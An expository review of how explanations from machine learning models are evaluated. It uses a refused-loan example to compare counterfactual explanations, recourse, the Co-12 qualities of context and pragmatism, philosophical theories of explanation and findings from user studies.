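# Context and pragmatism in evaluating AI explanations: user studies and the measures that can replace them

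## Explanations, their users and three ways to evaluate them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. A bank's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic system turns inputs into a score or a label, but with many modern models, especially neural networks, nobody can tell the reason for a given output by reading the model's parameters. Researchers have developed many methods that produce explanations, including rankings of the inputs that mattered most, heatmaps laid over images, short rules, and sentences in plain English.

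How to tell a good explanation from a bad one is much less settled. The answer depends partly on whether the explanation is true to what the model does, and partly on whether it is useful to the person who receives it. To assess usefulness, researchers normally run a user study, in which they give people explanations and record how they perform, what they choose or how they rate what they saw. User studies are slow and expensive, so replacing them with measures that a computer can calculate alone is appealing.

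*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms a person can understand, of some aspect of a machine learning model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. "Reasoning" covers how the model reached a particular decision, "functioning" covers its internal workings, and "behaviour" covers how it operates as seen from its inputs and outputs. The definition is broad, but it requires that a person can understand the explanation, so a complete printout of a neural network's parameters would not count for most readers, however accurate it was.

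### A refused loan

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the input for the model to give another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, someone who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan, and a model scores her application. The bank refuses the loan and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. In the formal version, the model returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v₁, v₂, …*; if *V* had instead taken the values *v₁′, v₂′, …*, and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have returned *p′*. For the applicant, *V* is income, the two values are £30,000 and £45,000, and the two outputs are refusal and approval.

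The statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so it doesn't require looking inside the model. A bank can issue it without disclosing how its scoring works, and the applicant can follow it without knowing what a neural network is.

There is usually more than one such statement about the same refusal. Wachter and colleagues took the ideal counterfactual to be the one that changes as little as possible, but they also thought a varied set would often help people more than the single nearest one, partly because some variables are easier to change than others. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives a made-up example of such a set for a person whom a model has denied credit. The decision would change if she went from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opened both a savings account and a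 retirement account.

Ustun and colleagues' goal was recourse, which they defined as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. Other researchers, as *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) records, use the word for a set of changes a person could make to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. This second definition is more useful for evaluation because one can ask how hard a particular set of changes would be.

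A counterfactual explanation can be true and still offer no recourse, as when a bank tells a man of 60 that the model would have approved him at 40. Ustun and colleagues point out that the original method for generating counterfactuals does nothing to prevent such explanations. Their own method first sorts the inputs by whether a person can change them. Age is immutable. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because a person can acquire one but cannot get rid of it. Income and debt are actionable, within limits. Ustun and colleagues also show that a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold) can leave some people with no recourse if even one input is immutable.

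Even if the person can change every item in the explanation, she may not know how. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". To raise her income to £45,000, the applicant might have to change jobs, and if the bank also scores the length of time with an employer, that would lower another input. The definition above holds every other variable constant, which may not be possible in practice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore want recommendations to come from a causal model that represents how a change in one of the applicant's circumstances affects the rest.

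The later survey separates the question of what profile would have led to the loan from the question of what actions would have led the applicant to develop that profile. Answering the second requires knowing how the inputs influence one another, which observational data alone cannot establish. Either answer also becomes outdated if the bank updates its model. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) states explicitly that the approval promised to Alice, a refused mortgage applicant, holds only if the classifier is the same when she reapplies. The distinction between explanation and recourse remains current in credit research, where *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats it as a key development.

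The explanation about age can still be useful, depending on what the reader needs to do. Wachter and colleagues listed three things an explanation might do for the person who receives it: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a better result next time. "You would have to be 40" doesn't show a 60-year-old applicant anything he can change. But if he lives somewhere that forbids lenders to hold age against applicants, it may be the most useful thing the bank could tell him, because it gives him grounds to contest the decision.

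Readers also differ in what they know. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing division of users into AI novices, data experts who use machine learning for analysis and decisions, and AI experts who design the models. The loan applicant is most likely a novice. The bank's developers, looking at the same refusal, may want summary statistics to help find a fault in the model.

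### Real users, lay people and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way to classify evaluations, which is by who takes part and what those people do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a system built to help doctors diagnose patients with a particular disease. The best way to show that it works is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. They add that researchers should measure how much explanations written by humans would have helped, since a machine's explanation might be better than none and still be poor. For the loan model, researchers would give the explanations to real applicants the bank had refused, then check a year later how many had obtained credit. Few people run such studies because they are difficult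 to do.

*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Lay participants can stand in for experts, which makes the pool larger and the study cheaper. In one typical design, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In a loan version, they might read a fictional applicant's file and say what would have to change for approval. This tests whether people understand the explanation, but not whether a real applicant would, or could, follow the advice.

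*Functionally grounded* evaluation replaces results from people with a proxy, a quantity that can be computed without them. A common proxy is sparsity, which measures how few features a model or an explanation uses, on the theory that people cope better with fewer. In Ustun and colleagues' example, sparsity would rate the advice to cut the debt above the advice to open two accounts, because it changes one item instead of two. Yet many people would find it much easier to fill in two bank forms than to come up with $2,250. A proxy like this is very easy to compute, but its usefulness depends entirely on how well it tracks the result it replaces. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought proxies most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the type of model.

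### The Co-12 list and the 2022 review

Five years later, Nauta and colleagues published what is still one of the most detailed surveys of how researchers evaluate explanations. They divided explainability into twelve qualities, called the "Co-12" because each name begins with "co", as they objected to treating it as something a method either has or lacks. Six of the qualities concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Three concern its presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. The other three concern the user: context, coherence and controllability.

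Four of the twelve matter for the comparison between user studies and their substitutes:

- **Correctness** is how faithful the explanation is to the model.
- **Compactness** is the size of the explanation.
- **Coherence** is how well the explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs, or roughly how plausible it looks.
- **Context** is how relevant the explanation is to its user and their needs.

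People easily confuse correctness with coherence. Nauta and colleagues borrow a well-known example of an image classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who knows about dogs, so it scores badly on coherence, but it correctly describes what this bad classifier does. The reverse also happens and is more dangerous. An explanation that highlights the animal's face would reassure people but misdescribe the model.

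An explanation can fail on context even when it does well on all the other criteria. The explanation given to the man of 60 is correct and very compact. It may even be coherent, if he already suspected that lenders prefer younger borrowers, but it does nothing to help him get a loan.

For their review, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve major AI and computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search returned 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar material left 494. They then kept only original work that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model, leaving 361 papers, of which 312 introduced a new method. The sorting involved judgement, and two reviewers who independently checked 81 of the papers agreed on 68. Many of the 81 were picked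 because the initial reader was unsure about them.

Of the 312 papers, a third (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, in practice a few examples that looked convincing, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, so roughly 16 of the 312 papers tested a new explanation method with the kind of person it was meant for. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

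These numbers are dated. The most recent papers in the sample are from 2020, and the sample covers only papers from leading conferences with certain words in their titles. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and confirmed a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%, but this count is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

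These figures do not show that user studies fell from 22% to under 1%. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases, such as "human experiment" or "user evaluation", and treated the other 18,000 as having no human study. Their printed search terms do not include "user study", so the search could miss a paper that mentions one in its abstract, and 0.7% is better read as a minimum. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the paper-by-paper count by Nauta and colleagues suggests the error could be larger. Mangold and colleagues, who reviewed 65 user studies, also describe evaluation as still mostly technical in 2025, but they take their one-in-five figure from Nauta and colleagues rather than from a new count.

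The low number of user studies would matter less if other measures could replace them. Many computed measures exist for correctness and compactness; Nauta and colleagues list about forty papers that measured the size of an explanation. Context looks like the hardest case, because judging relevance to a user seems to require a user. Nauta and colleagues write that it is "naturally" evaluated with user studies, but they also report two quantitative methods that don't need them. The first, which they call pragmatism, uses domain knowledge to assign a cost to acting on a counterfactual explanation, with an infinite cost for advice such as becoming younger. The second is the simulated user study, in which a program replaces the person and applies, for example, a fixed rule about which inputs a user would distrust.

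There was little evidence behind either measure. Among the 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues found only two that measured pragmatism (Pawelczyk and colleagues; Rawal and Lakkaraju) and two that used simulated users (Ribeiro and colleagues; Singla and colleagues). These papers show that researchers can compute such numbers, but they don't establish whether the numbers predict what happens to real applicants. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed the question of which proxies are best for which real-world applications as an open problem.

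## What "context" and "pragmatism" mean

Both of the substitutes that Nauta and colleagues found are meant to measure context. Nauta and colleagues define context as relevance to the user and their needs, including the user's level of expertise, and sum it up in the question "How much does the explanation matter in practice?" Nobody can therefore score an explanation for context without knowing who will read it and what for.

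### Context and the qualities closest to it

Context is closely related to four other Co-12 properties. Correctness is how well the explanation fits the model, coherence is how well it fits the reader's beliefs, compactness is its size, and composition is its format and organisation.

An explanation can have any one of these four qualities without suiting its context, or suit its context without having that quality. The invented cases below all concern the applicant who earns £30,000 and wants to know how to get the loan.

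| Quality | It holds, but context fails | It fails, but context holds |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model would have approved her if she had opened her first bank account ten years earlier. This is true, and she can't change it. | The bank tells her that an income of £45,000 would be enough. The real threshold is £48,000. |
| Coherence | The model tends to refuse people with large debts. She already believed this, and she has no debts. | Moving some of her money into a new savings account would get her the loan. She finds this absurd, but it is true and she could do it tomorrow. |
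| Composition | She receives a clear, well-labelled chart of the model's error rate across all applicants. | She receives the income she would need, in the middle of a page of unexplained codes. |
| Compactness | She receives one word, "age". | She receives a two-page plan with every step she would have to take, in order. |

The figure of £45,000 is relevant even though it is false, because it answers her question. She might spend a year reaching that income, only to be refused again. If context were defined so that a false explanation always failed on it, a low score would be hard to interpret. The bank would not know whether its explanations were untrue or irrelevant, and those faults need different fixes.

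Coherence is the easiest of the four to confuse with context, because both depend on the reader. The difference shows when her goal changes but her beliefs don't. If she gives up on the loan and decides to complain to a regulator, the £45,000 figure fits her beliefs as well as before but is much less useful to her.

The boundary between context and composition is less sharp. Nauta and colleagues place "suitable terminology" under composition, but whether terminology is suitable depends on the reader. Differences in clarity between formats that hold for nearly everyone belong to composition. If a format suits bankers but confuses applicants, the problem is also one of context.

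The vocabulary also varies between papers. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses "contextfullness" for a different property, whether an explanation comes with the conditions under which it holds. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls that property "translucence" and uses "context" for a person's purpose in requesting an explanation. Purpose is only one part of context in the Co-12 sense.

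### Role, expertise, task and situation

An explanation's relevance depends mostly on four things about the reader. *Role* is the reader's relation to the model, such as building it, using it or being affected by its decisions. *Expertise* is what the reader knows. Sokol and Flach separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the field where the model is used, and a loan officer may know a lot about lending and nothing about machine learning. *Task* is what the reader is trying to do with the explanation, and *situation* is the circumstances in which they do it.

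The distinction between task and situation comes from *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the explanation qualities found in 29 papers and lists relevance to the task separately from fit with the situation. For example, a complex chart might contain what a doctor needs for a diagnosis but still be useless to her if she has thirty seconds to read it.

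Suppose a bank shows three people the same sentence: "The model refused this application and would have approved it at an income of £45,000."

The applicant knows nothing about machine learning but knows more than anyone at the bank about her own prospects at work. She reads the sentence at home and has weeks to think about it. The sentence is relevant to her because it gives her a target, although she might prefer one she could reach sooner.

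The loan officer has the applicant on the phone and has to decide whether to accept the refusal or overrule it. She learns from the sentence that the application fell well short on income. Her decision depends on how certain the model was and whether it often makes mistakes about people like this applicant, but the sentence includes neither.

The developer is trying to find out why the model refuses so many self-employed people. A counterfactual about one applicant hardly helps her, because she needs the pattern across thousands of applicants. It would be useful to her only if the figure were strange enough to suggest a bug, such as a required income of £4.5 million.

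The sentence is equally correct, compact and well laid out in all three readings. Changing one part of the context also changes what a reader needs. If the bank asks the same officer to check whether the model complies with the law, her task changes and she needs to know everything the model takes into account. If she has a free afternoon for the original decision, her situation changes and she can use a longer explanation. An applicant who builds credit models for a living has the expertise to use a full list of the model's weights.

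Role is the hardest part to isolate. Liao and colleagues report that Suresh and colleagues objected to sorting people by role because someone in any role might want to check a model for bias. Suresh and colleagues sorted them by knowledge and objectives instead. Those two cover much of what people mean by role, but they leave out the person's power to act. If a model gives too much weight to postcodes, a developer who learns this can change the model and an officer can overrule it, while the applicant can only complain or move to another postcode.

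People in different roles can also need different kinds of explanation. In *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) note that many explanations that software generates after a model produces its output are most useful to engineers, who use them to prevent gross errors. Medical staff who rely on a system need what Theunissen and Browning call an "institutional explanation" of why the system is reliable and appropriate for its task.

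There is little evidence on how much the situation matters. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) gave six experienced paediatricians the file of a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of ADHD. The doctors rated how important various pieces of information would be in an explanation of the diagnosis in seven situations. In five, they explained the diagnosis to a colleague or a parent, and in two, a computer system gave them a diagnosis. The other party agreed with them in some situations but not in others.

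The ratings differed only subtly between the situations in which the doctors did the explaining. For example, they rated a description of the condition as more important for a parent than for a colleague. The differences between individual doctors were much larger. One gave counterfactual information a median rating of 4 out of 5 across those situations, and another gave it a 2. Six people are too few to show that situation is unimportant, and the study didn't vary time pressure. But the individual differences are a problem for any scheme like the four-part one, because these doctors had the same role and task and still wanted different things.

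All six also expected to need less extensive explanations once they had worked with the computer system for a while and found most of its advice correct. Familiarity with the particular system is thus another kind of expertise, and a doctor may need a different explanation after a year of using it than in her first week.

### Which qualities matter for which task

Liao and colleagues studied the effect of task more directly, with two surveys. They listed six purposes for which people seek explanations: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how a system works with one's own data, learning about a field, and auditing a model. They also compiled twelve criteria for a good explanation. Several match Co-12 qualities under other names ("faithfulness" is correctness), while others, such as actionability, are not separate items in Co-12. Participants rated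 the importance of each criterion for each purpose on a scale from 1 to 5.

Liao and colleagues first surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI. They recruited them by inviting 25 established researchers and asking them to pass the invitation on. Each specialist answered for one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan assessment. The choice of application made no significant difference to the ratings, but with about seven people per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

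The second survey used crowd workers who owned financial assets and covered only an AI system that helps people with their investments. It left out model improvement because few of these workers would have experience with it. The workers first learned the twelve criteria from examples about film recommendations and had to pass at least half of the exercises. Thirty-seven finished, and Liao and colleagues excluded five who took less than ten minutes, leaving 32.

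The table gives mean ratings for half of the criteria and three of the purposes, with the specialists' figure before the end users' figure.

| Criterion | Assessing capability | Supporting a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.09 / 4.12 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 4.78 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.20 / 4.28 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.49 / 3.72 |
| Completeness | 3.23 / 3.69 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 4.37 / 4.19 |
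| Actionability | 3.69 / 3.88 | 3.91 / 4.03 | 3.06 / 3.66 |
| Interactivity | 3.80 / 3.75 | 4.29 / 3.81 | 3.89 / 3.97 |
| Compactness | 4.00 / 3.12 | 3.31 / 2.84 | 3.03 / 2.62 |

Faithfulness had the highest average across all purposes in both groups. It was clearly ahead for auditing, but for assessing what a system can do, participants put comprehensibility slightly above it. One explained that leaving out some details might help a newcomer. Completeness varied the most between purposes. The specialists ranked it third of the twelve for auditing and last for supporting a decision, which makes sense because an auditor has to know about everything the model uses and a person making one decision does not.

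The two groups disagreed most visibly about personalisation, which is how well an explanation fits the user's preferences for detail and style. When the purpose was to adjust how a system works with one's own data, end users rated personalisation 4.09 and specialists rated it 2.94. The specialists preferred interactivity for supporting decisions, perhaps because they imagined users asking follow-up questions, whereas the users may have wanted the system to get the explanation right the first time. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups' priorities shifted from one purpose to another.

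End users rated compactness last or second to last for every purpose. This is inconvenient for evaluators, because an explanation's size is one of the easiest things to compute. People may still value short explanations for being easy to understand, in which case that preference would have shown up in the ratings for comprehensibility instead.

These are 67 people's opinions about imagined tasks, and Liao and colleagues warn that actual behaviour may differ. They deliberately left contesting a decision out of their list of purposes, and the list has no separate item for recourse. Both matter to the refused applicant, so the middling scores for actionability don't show that people refused a loan care little about what they could do next.

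### The pragmatics of explanation

Philosophers of science were debating this dependence on the audience decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) describes both sides. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, regardless of the audience. Pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience, so a correct explanation can still be a bad one.

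Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known pragmatic theory in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He took an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and identified the question with three elements, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the *topic*, the fact that the person wants explained.
- X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes P.
- R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer.

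An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears the relation R to P and X. The question presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that at least one relevant A is true.

The applicant's question, "Why did the bank refuse me?", can express several questions in this sense, so a true explanation may answer one she didn't mean. If X contains only refusal and approval, her income may be the answer. If she means "why me, and not my colleague on the same salary?", income can't be the answer, but her debts might be. R can vary as well. She may want to know what she could change, or whether the bank relied on something the law forbids.

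Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the standard objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). Van Fraassen had put no general limit on the relevance relation R, and they showed that without one, any truth can explain any other. For example, suppose it is true that the bank refused the loan (P) and that Saturn was in Pisces that morning (A). If X is a contrast class in which only P is true, and R is defined so that only A bears it to P and X, then A is the only relevant answer, and the position of Saturn explains the refusal. Van Fraassen had tests for ranking answers, including how strongly A favours P over the alternatives, but Kitcher and Salmon argued that these don't rule out such cases.

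The objection applies to any evaluation that leaves relevance entirely to the user. An applicant who believes in astrology might be very satisfied with the explanation about Saturn. The 2018 paper acknowledges this difficulty and asks how a pragmatic account could be "reasonably non-subjective".

Part of the answer is fairly simple for machine learning models, because anyone with access to a model can change an input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Evaluators can therefore require that R include only facts on which the output depends. Correctness then limits which facts can be relevant, and the choice among the remaining explanations depends on the user's needs.

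In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, which he defines as uttering words with the intention of making something understandable. The speaker must believe that the words correctly answer the question, and must intend the audience to understand by coming to know that the answer is correct. Whether the explanation is good depends partly on what the audience already knows and what kind of answer would suit them. Software presumably has no such intentions, so for an automated letter the explainer would be the bank, or whoever decided what refused applicants would read.

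Andrés Páez brought this tradition to AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). He argued that researchers need an account of what understanding a model is before they can say what explanations of it should achieve. He also accepted explanations that are not strictly true, so a simpler model that only approximates the original could still provide understanding. Here the pragmatic approach conflicts with correctness, and the objection by Kitcher and Salmon matters more as the requirement of truth is loosened.

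Nyrup and Robinson developed "explanatory pragmatism" for medical AI. It holds that explainability is relative to an audience and a purpose, so two people who disagree about whether a credit model is explainable may simply have different purposes in mind. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* announces a 2026 revision of the approach that treats explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular setting and draws on research into AI literacy.

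### The pragmatism measure

The measure Nauta and colleagues call pragmatism is much narrower. It covers only how hard it would be for a person to act on a counterfactual explanation.

In van Fraassen's terms, the measure fixes the question in advance. The topic is the refusal, and the only alternative is approval. The relevance relation admits only changes to the applicant's own circumstances that would reverse the decision, and the measure ranks those changes by difficulty. This is a sensible question for an applicant who wants the loan. Ranking by difficulty also distinguishes repaying a loan from becoming younger, which score the same on compactness because each changes a single item.

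The measure leaves out much of what makes an explanation suit its user, including whether she understands it. The cost depends on the recommended change, not its wording. "Reduce your revolving utilisation to 30%" has the same cost whether or not the applicant knows that it refers to how much of her credit limit she uses. She may also understand the words but draw the wrong conclusion. Sokol and Flach warn that people are tempted to read such advice causally. For example, opening a savings account might change the model's output without making her any more likely to repay.

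The measure also doesn't capture whether the explanation answers the question the person asked. A loan officer who wants to know how certain the model is can't learn that from a counterfactual, however easy it is to act on, and neither can an applicant who wants to know why her colleague got the loan.

The ranking can be reversed for someone who wants to contest a decision. The explanation about age would get the worst possible score, even though it could give the 60-year-old applicant grounds for a complaint.

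The measure also leaves out calibrated trust, which Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe as a match between how trustworthy a system seems to its user and how trustworthy it is. The loan officer needs calibrated trust to know when to overrule the model. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, both groups rated the communication of uncertainty above 4 out of 5 for supporting decisions. A counterfactual's cost contains no information about uncertainty. Advice to repay one loan has the same cost whether the model is right about 95% of similar applicants or 60%.

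## Why context is normally tested with users, and what such tests can miss

Researchers seldom write out the case for testing context with people, perhaps because it looks obvious. It has four premises:

1. Context is a relation between an explanation and a user.
2. The model and its data contain no record of the user's side of that relation.
3. Designers' guesses about the user's side are unreliable.
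4. Users' behaviour, or what they report, reveals whether an explanation suits them.

If all four are true, the sensible way to find out whether an explanation suits its users is to test it with some of them. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about medicine in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They hold that an explanation's success depends on the user and the user's circumstances as well as on the model. Researchers therefore can't determine whether an explanation succeeds by comparing it with a dataset of correct answers, as they would for a model's predictions.

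### The user's side of the relation

The first premise follows from the definition of context, but one can object that who the user is often makes no difference to whether an explanation is good. Advice to become younger is useless to every applicant, and a page of unexplained codes confuses almost anyone. An evaluator could count these as faults in the explanation without testing users.

That works for explanations that fail everybody, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the rest. Even readers with the same role and task can want different things, as the six paediatricians did. Context is therefore a relation, but assessing a relation doesn't always require a trial. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, yet a shop that has a customer's measurements can choose the right pair without her trying it on. The argument for user studies therefore also needs the claim that nobody has the equivalent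 information about an explanation's readers.

This is mostly true for the refused applicant. The bank's data may include her income, her debts and how long she has been in her job, but not whether a promotion is coming, whether her sister would lend her money to clear a debt, or whether she would rather complain than reapply.

However, people may already know things that the data leave out, such as that applicants can't become younger. A regulator who audits credit models may work from a written list of what an explanation must contain, and the bank can go through that list without asking anyone. Suh and colleagues otherwise insist on tests with people, but they allow a similar exception for science. When researchers use explanations to find out what principles a model has learned, specialists can check those principles directly, so a wider test of how well people understand the explanations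 is probably unnecessary.

The second premise fails in such cases, so the argument gives no reason to run a user study on relevance. But what people already know usually answers only part of the question. The bank knows that paying off a debt is possible, but not whether this applicant would find it easier than changing jobs. A list of required contents doesn't show that the regulator's staff will read a chart correctly. Users' needs also change as they get to know a system.

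### How well designers guess

When nobody has recorded what users need, many designers try to imagine it. Suh and colleagues read 237 relevant papers, all of which mentioned something like user evaluation or feedback, and found that 109 (46%) contained no evaluation with people. Many of these 109 papers implied, and some stated, that the explanation was intuitively obvious because it was short or in plain language. Suh and colleagues argue that even a short text in the reader's own language can be confusing. They also cite research in which specialists greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to build.

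The disagreements between specialists and end users in the surveys by Liao and colleagues also suggest that designers can misjudge users. But the two groups agreed about much else, so designers seem to know something about users.

Designers can also correctly predict how users will react. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) designed good and deliberately poor versions of two systems, a chatbot that recommends courses to students and a system that assesses welfare applications. The poor versions had less varied explanations, didn't match what the user wanted to know or already knew, and did little to encourage interaction. Participants gave the good versions an average of about 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58.

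Still, the poor versions had all of these faults at once. A designer who can foresee that users will dislike such a system may be unable to tell which of two carefully made explanations will serve them better, which is what a bank would usually need to know. The third premise is therefore safest when the choice is close. A competent designer's opinion is often enough to identify gross failures.

### What user studies measure

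The claim that behaviour or reports reveal context covers several kinds of evidence, which can disagree with one another.

| Measure | What researchers record | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | How well people do the work that the explanation should help with | Whether loan officers approve more of the people who go on to repay |
| Prediction of the model's output | How often people correctly say what the model will do | Whether participants can tell which fictional applicants the model would refuse |
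| Reliance | How often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong | Whether officers accept sound refusals and overrule mistaken ones |
| Action taken | What people do after they receive the explanation | Whether a refused applicant clears a debt and reapplies |
| Ratings | How people answer questions about satisfaction, understanding or trust | Whether the applicant says that the letter was clear and helpful |

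Task performance and reliance overlap, but both are worth recording. Suppose an explanation leads officers to accept everything the model recommends. If the model's recommendations are better than the officers' own decisions, their results will improve even though they no longer catch its mistakes.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviews 73 papers describing 77 user studies and sorts what those studies evaluated into 30 components of a meaningful explanation. Eleven describe the explanation as the user experiences it, such as whether it is understandable, sufficient or actionable. Seventeen describe how it affects the user's interaction with the system, such as their trust in it. The last two are the user's performance on the task and the discovery of new insights. The reviewers match context, as the Co-12 list defines it, to nine of the 30 components, including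 usefulness, sufficiency and actionability. A single question about whether an explanation was "relevant" would therefore miss most of what researchers have included under context.

Trust in the system was the most common measure, used in 46 of the 77 studies. Thirty-one measured understanding of the system, 22 measured satisfaction with the explanation, and only 20 measured performance on the task. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably inflated the top two figures. In their healthcare review of 82 user studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also describe understanding, trust and performance as the usual things to measure.

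The 30 components do not include whether people later acted on an explanation. This is partly because the 2024 review covers only systems that support a decision, and it counts as end users only people who work with the system's output. That includes a loan officer but not the applicant whom the decision affects.

Researchers can measure a component such as understanding by asking participants how well they understand a system or by having them predict its output. The results may differ. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes earlier research in which lay people overestimated how well they understood a system after seeing inadequate explanations, then rated their understanding lower once they had taken a test.

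Wijekoon and colleagues took great care in building their rating scale. They started with 40 statements, 33 from existing questionnaires and seven of their own, and edited these down to 32. Thirteen specialists then judged how relevant each statement was, and 18 were kept. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The statements cover learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, and several are directly about context, such as "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs."

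In a pilot with 238 people, answers to the different statements were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.96). Thirty-five participants answered again four weeks later, and their two scores correlated at 0.76. The scale is therefore stable, which is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. One underlying factor accounted for much of the variation, so a high score may reflect a generally favourable impression more than four separate qualities. Wijekoon and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from a person's answers whether they had seen a good or a poor version, and it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pilot had no task that researchers could score, so it doesn't show that people who gave high ratings had learned anything.

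### Explanations that carry no information

One way to check whether users' reports reveal context is to give some users an explanation that cannot help them. Psychologists call such an explanation *placebic*. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they showed that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Shymanski and colleagues applied it to AI in two experiments that compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones. They call an explanation actionable if it adds information a person could use in later decisions, and it need not include instructions for reversing a decision.

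The larger experiment was about Social Security, the US state pension. Participants saw details of invented people, including marital status and lifespan, and chose the age at which each person should start claiming benefits to collect the most money overall. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people through the online research platform Prolific and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone did ten practice cases and saw the best answer after each.

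One group received no explanations. A second received placebic messages, which only restated the answer, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third received actionable messages. For the same case, this group was told that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten test cases without explanations, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

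*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that used chess puzzles to teach two tactics, forks and pins, to workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a mistake in practice, all participants saw the recommended move. The placebic group also read a message such as "This move is the most advantageous", while the actionable group read, for example, that the move forked the king and the rook. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so people scored higher when they solved it faster and with fewer wrong moves.

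| Group | Pension choices: mean error in years (lower is better) | Chess: mean test score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 3.05 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 2.52 | 0.129 |

In both experiments, the actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025 for pensions and 0.024 for chess). Its advantage over the group given no explanation wasn't significant for chess scores or for errors in the pension choices (*p* = 0.073), although it earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups in the pension experiment.

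The ratings did not separate the good explanations from the empty ones. In the pension experiment, participants rated their satisfaction with the AI agent on a seven-point scale, and the two groups' averages were equivalent to within half a point (*p* = 0.048, only just under the usual threshold). In the chess experiment, none of the three ratings differed significantly between groups. This is weaker evidence, because a study with about 30 people in each group could easily have missed a moderate difference.

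The chess scores also call for some caution. Shymanski and colleagues dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants had left them unfinished, taken over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but it also removed some of the worst performances, and the remaining scores came from only 70 people. The pension experiment is better evidence because it has no comparable problem.

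The ratings may still have had some value, since participants who made smaller errors in the pension test tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (*r* = −0.39) and to say that the explanations had helped them more (*r* = −0.32). But they had seen their error and bonus after every test answer before they gave these ratings, so they may have been rating their own success. Shymanski and colleagues could also show neither a difference nor equivalence between the two groups' ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

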